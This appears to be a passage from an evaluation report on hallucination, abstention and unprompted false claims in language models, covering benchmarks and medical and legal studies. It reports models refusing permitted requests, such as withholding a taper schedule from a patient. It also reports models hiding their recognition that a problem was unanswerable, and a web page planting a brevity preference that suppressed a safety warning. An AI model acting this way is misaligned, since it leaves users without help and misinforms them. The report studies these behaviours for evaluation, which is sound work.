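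Users rarely ask about invented concepts, so the benchmark's practical value depends on whether models treat rare real concepts the same way. Jung and Gonen compared the invented concepts with rare real ones, which appeared at most 15 times in the document collection, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts correlated more strongly with abstention on rare concepts (0.78) than with abstention on common ones (0.31). Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, such as by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typo.

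This is good evidence that a model that bluffs about invented concepts will also bluff about rare ones, but it doesn't show that the model will bluff equally often about both. The right reply can also differ, since a model should always decline to define an invented disease but should define a rare one if it knows it.

In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues ran a similar test on 13 models, all from 2024. They mixed the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make 8,000 made-up names, and had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Llama 3.1 405B treated the fewest invented names as real (7%) and Mistral 7B the most (86%), with GPT-4o at 42%.

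*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) includes three tasks that a model should decline: giving scientific references that support a false claim, describing a famous meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped, and listing more items than exist, such as two continents with "v" in their names. GPT-4 did best of the 14 models, which are now old, but still answered 29% of the time on average. It never described an impossible meeting, but it supplied references for false claims 48% of the time.

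Declining may not be the only acceptable reply to the request for references. About two-thirds of the papers GPT-4 listed were real, and someone studying a medical myth might want to know which papers support it. Ravichander and colleagues give no credit for such a list, even if every paper on it exists.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of questions, with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and some leave out a necessary detail. In one, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog that was prescribed a dose in milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The main measure is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero on MediQ, a set of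 medical questions.

Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often expressed doubt, but they then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same pattern in reasoning models that recognised internally that a problem had no solution but didn't say so. These errors come more from too low a threshold for answering than from a lack of knowledge.

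Longer reasoning didn't always make matters worse. On invented terms, GPT-OSS 20B made up a meaning 55% of the time at low reasoning effort and 41% at medium effort. But these figures cover only finished replies, and at medium effort the model often ran out of space before finishing.

| Test | What the model should decline | Limit tested | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomBench | Questions about invented terms and names | What anyone can know | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
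| HalluLens | Questions about invented names | What anyone can know | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B |
| HALoGEN | References for false claims, impossible meetings, overlong lists | What anyone can know | GPT-4, Llama 3 70B |
| AbstentionBench | Six kinds of unanswerable question | Mostly what anyone can know; for recent events, what the model knows | o1, a model distilled from DeepSeek R1 |

### Going past a limit unasked

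In all of these tests, the question is beyond the model's competence. The tests measure whether the model declines to answer, but not whether it would exceed its competence unprompted during an ordinary request, for example by adding a dosage, legal citation or diagnosis that the reply didn't need.

A small check by Jung and Gonen suggests that the difference matters. They read 64 replies in which a model had correctly abstained and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about something related. Eleven of those contained false information, which is 17% of the 64 replies, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. For example, when asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" took place, Mistral 7B replied that it knew of no such well-known accident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in 2017. The benchmark counts this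 reply as a success, although it contains an unprompted misstatement.

Requests to summarise a text also allow a direct test, because the model should add nothing of its own. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements from summaries by the more reliable models in their study, and found that 17 added an outside fact and 83 misreported the source. When models rewrote a text in simpler language, 49 of 100 unsupported statements added new information. These are shares of errors, not of replies, and an added fact counts as an error even if it is true. That rule is right for testing whether a model keeps to the request, but it doesn't show how many misstatements the model volunteered.

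### Medical and legal advice

Few medical or legal evaluations separate what the user requested from what the model added. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Curbside Chatbots*. They gave 41 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, descriptions of 19 mental health cases, each in three versions written as if by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Some prompts asked what the model would recommend, and others asked whether it would recommend a particular type of treatment, such as medication or brain stimulation. Separately, 29 of the models rated long lists of treatments for the same cases, from −3 for a harmful choice to +3 for an excellent first choice.

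Flathers and colleagues then looked at treatments that came up in at least 5% of replies. When the question named a type of treatment, 136 of 777 of these treatments (18%) had an average rating below zero. When the question was open, only 8 of 239 (3%) did. Models therefore rarely volunteered treatments they rated poorly, but named them more often when asked about a type of treatment.

Much of this apparent restraint comes from the categories of treatment. Of the 136 poorly rated treatments, 73 were procedures such as brain stimulation, which models seldom mention unless asked. A recommendation in reply to the open question also isn't strictly unprompted, because the question is a request for advice.

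A poorly rated recommendation is also not necessarily a mistake. Models rather than doctors gave the ratings, which concerned first choices, whereas many of the recommendations were for later use. Of 541 replies that mentioned a benzodiazepine for anxiety, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or said it wasn't a first choice.

The same study comes closer to counting unrequested dosages, because its medication question asks whether the model would recommend any drugs, not how much to take. When models mentioned lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder, they gave a dose in 70 of 240 mentions to clinicians (29%) but in only 4 of 265 mentions to patients and caregivers (2%). Models evidently adjust what they volunteer to the apparent reader. The study has no answer key, so it can't show how many of the doses were wrong.

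Other medical studies record harmful content but not whether the user asked for it. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 15,555 real health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A judge model rated roughly one in five as high-risk, with problems including unsafe dosages and harmful self-diagnosis. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines to simulated patients in 23 of 27 trials. In 16 of those 23, its diagnosis was correct. If the patients had asked only for a diagnosis, these 16 replies would resemble one that gives a correct completion date and adds a false height record.

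Chatbots may often give patients advice they didn't ask for. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), two-thirds of patients' messages to a chatbot described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or cause, yet the chatbot frequently recommended treatments. Comparing each recommendation with the message before it would show how many were unrequested.

Rating scales can hide the distinction too. *HealMed* (2026) has graders give one score for content that is inappropriate, incorrect, misleading, irrelevant or unhelpful, so a true but unnecessary remark and a false one can both lower it. *CARE-MH* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model stays within its role. It has a yes-or-no flag for inappropriate unlicensed medical or therapeutic advice, but the flag covers both requested and volunteered advice.

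*TeleMedBench* (2026) has a useful rule for scoring severe fabrication in online consultations. Graders may check the claims of the model playing the doctor only against what the patient said in earlier turns. If the model says the patient has a fever and the patient later confirms it, the confirmation doesn't count as evidence. The rule measures whether the model had a basis for the claim when it made it, which is a closer measure of competence than whether the claim turned out to be true.

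Legal evaluations mostly check citations. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent mentioned in the models' essays. About 15% of mentions of laws and 67% of mentions of precedents were wrong. Because a legal essay needs authorities, the task arguably called for these citations even though it didn't request particular ones. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) uses direct requests for case authorities, and *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) includes trap questions whose right answer is that the provision does not exist. Giving one model both essays and direct requests on the same points of law would show whether it invents more authorities in essays than when asked for them directly.

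The best of the 33 models that *NitiBench+* (2026) tested on Thai law almost never invented a citation when citing from memory. Legal training helped GLM 5.3 Flash X Legal a little. It invented 11% of its citations, compared with 15% for the model it was built from. But Jung and Gonen found the opposite with SaulLM 7B, which hallucinated about 90% of the time on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its general-purpose base model. Training a model on a profession's material evidently doesn't guarantee that it will recognise the limits of its knowledge of that material.

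### Good judgement or blanket refusal?

A high abstention rate on invented concepts may mean that a model recognises its limits, or only that it refuses a lot. The Gemma models in HalluLens avoided describing invented medicines, but they refused to discuss real ones too. To tell the difference, an evaluator also has to measure abstention on questions that have answers. Bang and colleagues did this with 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia. The table shows both results.

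| Model | Declined invented names | Declined answerable questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 83% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 57% | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 4% | 54 |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 8% | 6 |

Llama 3.1 8B scored far better than GPT-4o on invented names, but it declined answerable questions almost as often as questions about invented names, so its score is weak evidence of judgement. GPT-4o accepted many invented names but distinguished the two sets of questions much better. The last column is only a rough guide because the two sets also differed in form.

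Precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, is a weaker safeguard. A model that always abstained would have a precision equal to the share of unanswerable questions in the test, which could be high.

A particular model may not be able to answer an answerable question. Bang and colleagues call every refusal in the third column false because the facts are probably in the models' training data, but a small model won't have learned all of them. Abstention is wrongful only if the model could have answered correctly. When Llama 3.1 8B did answer, it was right about 52% of the time. If it would have done equally well on the questions it declined, about half of its refusals were wrongful. The true share is probably lower, since it may have declined the harder questions. Asking those questions again and requiring an answer, as Koriat and Goldsmith did with their students,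 would show the true share.

A medical study shows why wrongful abstention needs its own score. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions across real requests for specialist advice. Omissions made up more than 80% of the models' potentially severe errors. An adviser who recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 25% for the worst model. A test that penalised only false or harmful recommendations would have given that adviser a perfect score.

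A model may also withhold something it knows. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) includes matched requests from patients and doctors. One patient has ten days of alprazolam left, can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule in all five graded replies, but gave one in all five when a psychiatrist asked about a similar case. Without the psychiatrist's request, a scorer couldn't tell whether the model was withholding a schedule or didn't know one.

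Across five models, omissions were worse in replies to patients by an average of 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.22 according to a second judge. The evidence for Claude Opus is weaker than the example suggests, because it graded its own replies in the first evaluation and the second judge found a gap of only 0.06. Gringras also chose cases in which safety training would conflict with good care, and the paired requests differed in more than the reader's profession. Whether such a refusal is wrongful depends partly on the third limit, since some people would say a chatbot shouldn't manage a patient's withdrawal from a drug even if it knows how.

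### What a low rate of false additions means

A model may make few unprompted false claims because it is cautious, because its knowledge is broad or because its replies are short. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions about familiar drugs and 100 about obscure ones. For all three, 99% of the claims they add about familiar drugs are correct. On obscure drugs, each model's added claims are as accurate as its answers to direct questions.

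| Model | Claims added, familiar drugs | Claims added, obscure drugs | Accuracy on obscure drugs when asked | False additions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 8 | 8 | 50% | About 4 |
| Knowledgeable | 200 | 200 | 99% | 4 |
| Selective | 200 | 4 | 50% | 4 |

The three models add the same number of false claims, but only the selective model gives evidence of holding back where its knowledge is poor. The terse model says little on any topic. The knowledgeable model may have good judgement, but these questions covered only what it knows, so the evaluator would need harder ones to test it. To tell the three apart, the evaluator needs to count all added claims, true and false, and ask direct questions about the same topics, including facts the model left out.

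Flathers and colleagues have data of this kind for lisdexamfetamine. Asked an open question about binge-eating disorder, models recommended the drug in 92% of replies to clinicians but only 18% of replies to patients. When patients asked about medication, the figure rose to 79%, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of the omissions in reply to the open question. The cause could be caution about drugs or a judgement that therapy should come first. Either way, a patient who didn't know to ask about medication would usually not have been told about the only drug approved for the disorder.

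Testing whether a model keeps to its role requires comparing its behavior in different roles. An evaluator could send the same requests under two system prompts, one for a ticket office and one for a clinic, and count the medical claims the user didn't request, whether true or false. A model that adjusts to its role should volunteer fewer of these claims at the ticket office. The requests should also include some for which saying nothing medical would be wrong, such as one from a visitor who mentions chest pain while asking about the stairs.

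## Should unprompted misstatements count for more?

An evaluator can report wrong answers and false additions separately, but has to combine them to rank models by a single number. The *weight* of a false addition is the number of wrong answers it counts for, so a weight above 1 means a false addition counts for more than a wrong answer.

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions. Model A gives 20 wrong answers and adds 5 false claims that nobody requested, while model B gives 12 wrong answers and adds 15 false claims. If w is the weight, the penalties are

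A = 20 + 5w and B = 12 + 15w.

| Weight of a false addition | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 | B |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 19.5 | B |
| 0.8 | 24 | 24 | Tie |
| 1 | 25 | 27 | A |
| 2 | 30 | 42 | A |

B has 8 fewer wrong answers and 10 more false additions, so the ranking changes when a false addition counts 8/10, or 0.8, as much as a wrong answer. The weight wouldn't affect the ranking if one model made fewer errors of both kinds. With only 100 questions, chance could easily move the gap in wrong answers from 8 to 3 or 13, which would put the tie at a weight of 0.3 or 1.3.

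### Arguments for a higher weight

A model that doesn't know a requested fact has to guess or disappoint the user by not answering, but it can leave out an extra fact with little downside. False statements that the user didn't ask for are therefore easier to avoid than wrong answers. This argument is the report's own analysis and not a published position.

Its premises support a slightly different conclusion. Under negative marking, the confidence threshold for a right answer worth 1 point was L / (1 + L), where L is the cost of an error. For a true claim worth v points to the user, it becomes

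L / (v + L).

If a correct answer to a question earns 1 point and an error loses 1 point, the model should be more than 50% sure of a fact before stating it. If a true fact that nobody requested earns only a quarter of a point, the model should be more than 80% sure before adding it, even though the penalty for an error is the same. That little is lost by omitting such a fact is therefore a reason to give less credit for true additions, not to penalize false ones more. Someone who thinks penalties should reflect carelessness rather than harm could still want a larger penalty for false additions.

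Another argument is that users may not check what they didn't ask about. If fewer people catch a false addition, it does more harm on average. *The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies* similarly argues that, in ordinary speech, listeners may accept a doubtful claim presented as background that they would reject if someone stated it outright. Applying this to chatbots is this report's inference, and whether it holds depends on how people read replies.

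The last argument for counting unprompted misstatements more is based on how people use assistants. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) reports that replies on Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, averaged 800 tokens, far longer than an answer on a short-form test. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) calls for experts to help build tests for the fields where people will use the models. Neither paper discusses how to weight misstatements, so it is an inference that errors in claims users didn't ask for should dominate the score if those claims make up most of what users read.

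Unprompted misstatements can make up most of the penalty without a higher weight. Suppose a model makes 20 prompted and 5 unprompted misstatements on 100 short questions, and 10 prompted and 40 unprompted misstatements on 100 ordinary requests. If both kinds have a weight of 1, unprompted misstatements make up 20% of the penalty on the short questions and 80% on the ordinary requests. Realistic prompts already make unprompted misstatements count for more, so raising their weight as well would count their frequency twice.

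### Do readers check additions less?

The closest evidence comes from psychology. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews research on the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although the biblical story is about Noah. In Erickson and Mattson's original study, people missed false details like this 52.3% of the time despite knowing the right ones. The rate fell to 26.5% when the researchers put the false detail at the start of a statement and asked whether the statement was true.

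The change of task may explain part of that fall. *Hungarian Structural Focus* describes a cleaner comparison by Bredart and Modolo, whose participants judged sentences throughout. They spotted the error more often when the sentence drew attention to the false name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals". Speckmann and Unkelbach found that paying people for right answers reduced the errors only slightly, so laziness doesn't seem to be the main cause.

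A chatbot can also put a false addition in the background, for example by writing that the Eiffel Tower, "the world's tallest structure until 1950", opened in 1889. But the people in these experiments knew about Noah. A user who doesn't know when the tower lost its record would have to look it up to spot the error, however carefully they read.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) measured how often users visibly question a chatbot. In 368,644 exchanges where a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of the replies asked for support or disputed what the chatbot had written. The study doesn't separate claims that users requested from claims that the chatbot added, and it can't detect checks that users made elsewhere.

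The figure still gives a sense of how much checking could matter. Suppose users catch 29% of wrong answers and no false additions. Out of 100 errors of each kind, 71 wrong answers and all 100 false additions would go uncaught. If uncaught errors did equal harm, the weight on false additions would be 100/71, or about 1.4. A weight of 2 would be justified on these grounds only if users caught at least half of all wrong answers, which seems unlikely unless they do a lot of checking outside the conversation.

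Readers also pay less attention to the later parts of a reply, where additions often appear. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to track where people looked as they read chatbots' replies, and found that the early part got more attention on average (*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*). *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study with 11 participants, reports that people tended to scan longer answers for relevant information, though they said they valued those answers. This evidence can support giving unprompted misstatements more weight, since readers who skim may absorb a false claim without examining it, but it can also support the opposite view, since they may skip the claim entirely.

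Added text can also make a wrong answer harder to catch. In an experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a wrong answer with an explanation got only 17.2% of the questions right, fewer than those who saw it without one. They were also less likely to ask a follow-up question. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that explanations from a language model made people worse at detecting wrong answers about a document. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell which were right.

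An explanation can have this effect even if every claim it adds is true, so weighting false additions more heavily wouldn't address the problem. An evaluator worried about it could instead penalize a wrong answer more when it comes with a persuasive explanation.

A direct test would give two groups of readers the same false date for the tower's height record. One group would have asked for that date, while the other would have asked only for the completion date and received the record date as an addition. The researchers would then record which readers checked the false date and which still believed it a day later.

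### Arguments for a lower weight

People usually ask a question because they want to act on the answer, so an error in the answer is more likely to change what they do than an error in a passing remark. This is also reasoning rather than a measured result, though the randomised part of the NOHARM study suggests that even experts act on only some of a model's advice. Wu and colleagues found that doctors with AI help often left the model's valuable recommendations out of their plans.

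The obvious reply is that some additions matter more than the answer. A wrong height record is harmless to most tourists, but a wrong dose added to a correct diagnosis could injure someone. An evaluator can combine this point with the one about checking by estimating the harm from each kind of error as

share of errors that users miss × share of those they act on × damage when they act.

Suppose users miss 70% of wrong answers and act on 80% of those they miss, while they miss 90% of false additions and act on only 20%. If both errors do the same damage when acted on, the expected harm is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for a wrong answer and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for a false addition, so a false addition should get about 0.3 times the weight of a wrong answer. If the addition is a drug dose that does five times as much damage, its weight rises to 1.6. These inputs are invented, but they show why using the same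 weight for travel and medical questions would be hard to defend.

Another objection is that penalties for additions would make replies terse, when a warning the user didn't ask for may be the most important part. Gringras argues similarly that, in medical safety, if training penalizes harmful content heavily and omissions hardly at all, an unsure model does best by refusing. He compares this to defensive medicine. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties, 93% reported practising it.

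In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five assistants on 100 everyday decisions, each with two or three critical points that the user needed to know. When the assistant's memory included a note that the user "prefers short, simple answers", the share of replies missing a critical point rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78% and 96% of the replies that left out a critical point gave no sign that anything was missing.

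In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain. After a web page had planted a preference for short answers without warnings, Gemini replied "Under an eave or awning" and left out the danger of carbon monoxide. A grader who checked only for false claims would find nothing wrong.

However, asking for brevity differs from penalizing errors, and a short answer can still include the warning. Given only the note about short answers, the same model kept the warning about distance from the house in a 23-word reply to the generator question. A lower weight also wouldn't protect warnings very well. If true additions earn nothing, v is zero in the formula above and the threshold is 100% for any penalty, however small, so a model gains nothing by adding a warning. Giving credit for useful warnings would bring the threshold below 100%.

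Users seem to like detail. Fradkin and colleagues used Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate what users value, and had a judge model score each reply's accuracy out of ten. They estimated that an average user would choose a reply scoring 10 over an otherwise similar one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. They also estimated that a reply one standard deviation longer than another would win 60% of the time, and that only 9% of users would prefer the shorter one.

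These votes don't establish how much unprompted misstatements should count, because users may have overlooked the errors or noticed them and not cared. Evaluators have more reason to penalise errors that users overlooked than errors they didn't care about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that 1,396 people surveyed in 2023 rated the importance of factual, informative replies at 89 out of 100 on average, which makes indifference seem less likely. Yet the scores they gave to actual replies were at least as closely related to features such as length and formatting as to text-based measures of the qualities they said they valued.

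People may also prefer longer replies that work no better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the clinical answers people preferred were longer, even when they were no safer. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), each extra 100 words from an AI tutor was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, so the kind of detail may matter more than the amount. The study was not a controlled experiment, and struggling students may have received longer explanations.

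Because the line between answers and additions is unclear, a grader can change a model's score by relabelling its errors whenever additions have a weight other than 1. At a weight of 0.5, A's penalty is 22.5 and B's is 19.5, so B wins. If a grader counted six of B's 15 false additions as part of the answers, B's penalty would rise to 18 + 9 × 0.5 = 22.5, a tie. A written rule would make the labels consistent, but another reasonable rule could give a different winner. This favours equal weight, because relabelling would then have no effect on the total.

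Omissions can also do harm directly, and they made up most of the potentially severe errors in the NOHARM study. That is a good reason to measure them, but it doesn't make false additions less harmful, so a model that leaves out a necessary warning and invents an unnecessary one has made two mistakes.

Omissions are also hard to measure. In Gringras's study, a detailed evaluation found some harm from omission in 551 replies, but a second judge with a simpler rubric found none in 477 of them. Two doctors who used the simpler rubric agreed with the second judge about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests that the problem was the rubric rather than the judge.

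### Ways to report the errors

Any scheme for reporting these errors gives developers some way to improve the score without making the model more reliable.

| Scheme | How to raise the score without more reliability | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| One weighted score | Train the model to stop after the answer | Also report the number of true additions |
| Two separate scores | Advertise the better one, or add easy facts to lower the false share | Report counts as well as shares |
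| Length budget | Cut filler and hedges but keep the doubtful claims | Check the claims and the critical warnings |
| Credit for true additions | Pad replies with easy facts or stock warnings | Give credit only for listed facts that the user needs |

A single weighted score is the easiest to use and probably the easiest to exploit. If B's developer trained it to add nothing, its penalty at a weight of 1 would fall from 27 to 12, well below A's 25, even though it answered no more questions correctly. Removing the 15 false claims would be a real benefit, but the training would also remove every true warning and leave the model no better at judging which of its claims are reliable. A weight below 1 creates another loophole. A model unsure of the tower's completion date could answer "in the nineteenth century" and add its best guess at the year as an extra, where an error would add less to its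 penalty.

The penalty could depend on how serious an error is rather than on whether the user asked for the information. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scores a reply as zero if it contains any safety-critical error. This avoids the dispute over what counts as an addition, but further critical errors in the same reply do not lower the score any further.

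Reporting two separate scores avoids the need to choose a weight, and a developer can't hide a rise in one kind of error behind a fall in the other. But readers have to decide what to do when the scores conflict, as they do for A and B. The report also needs to give counts next to the shares, because padding replies with easy facts lowers the share of additions that are false.

A length budget limits how much a model can add without requiring anyone to label the additions. HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, uses a soft version of this. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, the adjustment is

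adjusted score = s − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000),

where s is the original score on a scale from 0 to 1. On a 100-point scale, each 1,000 characters above 2,000 costs about 2.9 points, and a shorter reply gains at the same rate. KMed-31B's replies averaged about 4,400 characters, so it lost about 7 points.

Developers already write for this formula. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for medical questions, reports that adding a length target to the prompts cut the average reply from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. The formula adds about 4.7 points for that reduction alone. The prompts also included an instruction to cut filler but never doses or warning signs. If the system followed this instruction perfectly, the shorter replies would contain the same medical claims as before, including the false ones, and still score higher. Cutting too far lowered marks, since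 replies under 2,000 characters had the lowest average before the length adjustment.

Giving credit for true additions is the most direct way to avoid discouraging warnings, but it encourages padding. F1@K, the long-form score that rewards coverage, does this until a reply reaches its target number of facts. Judge models may make the problem worse by favoring longer replies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with an improvement of about 1.3 places in the judges' rankings on one set of questions. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that extra medical training raised one model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points, but the model's replies also became over 50% longer, and the gain fell to 4.6 points after a length adjustment. If false additions carried no penalty, the credit would also reward guessing, as OpenAI found with scores based only on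 accuracy.

Cahyono's lists of critical points suggest a better way to give credit. An evaluator would decide in advance which unrequested facts the user needs, such as the danger of carbon monoxide, and give credit only for those, not for easy facts about generators. A developer could still train a model to attach stock warnings to every reply, so the test would also need questions that call for no warning.

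Reporting two separate scores, with credit for listed warnings, seems the best default. Anyone who also publishes a weighted score should state the weight and the reason for it, because the weight is a judgement about harm that readers may not share. Norman and colleagues want developers to disclose error rates much as medicine labels disclose side effects, and the same reasoning applies to a weight. Readers who have the raw counts can apply their own weights. The evaluator could also report the weight at which the ranking of A and B changes. Readers choosing between them would then know that B is better if they think a false addition does less than 80% of the harm of a wrong answer.
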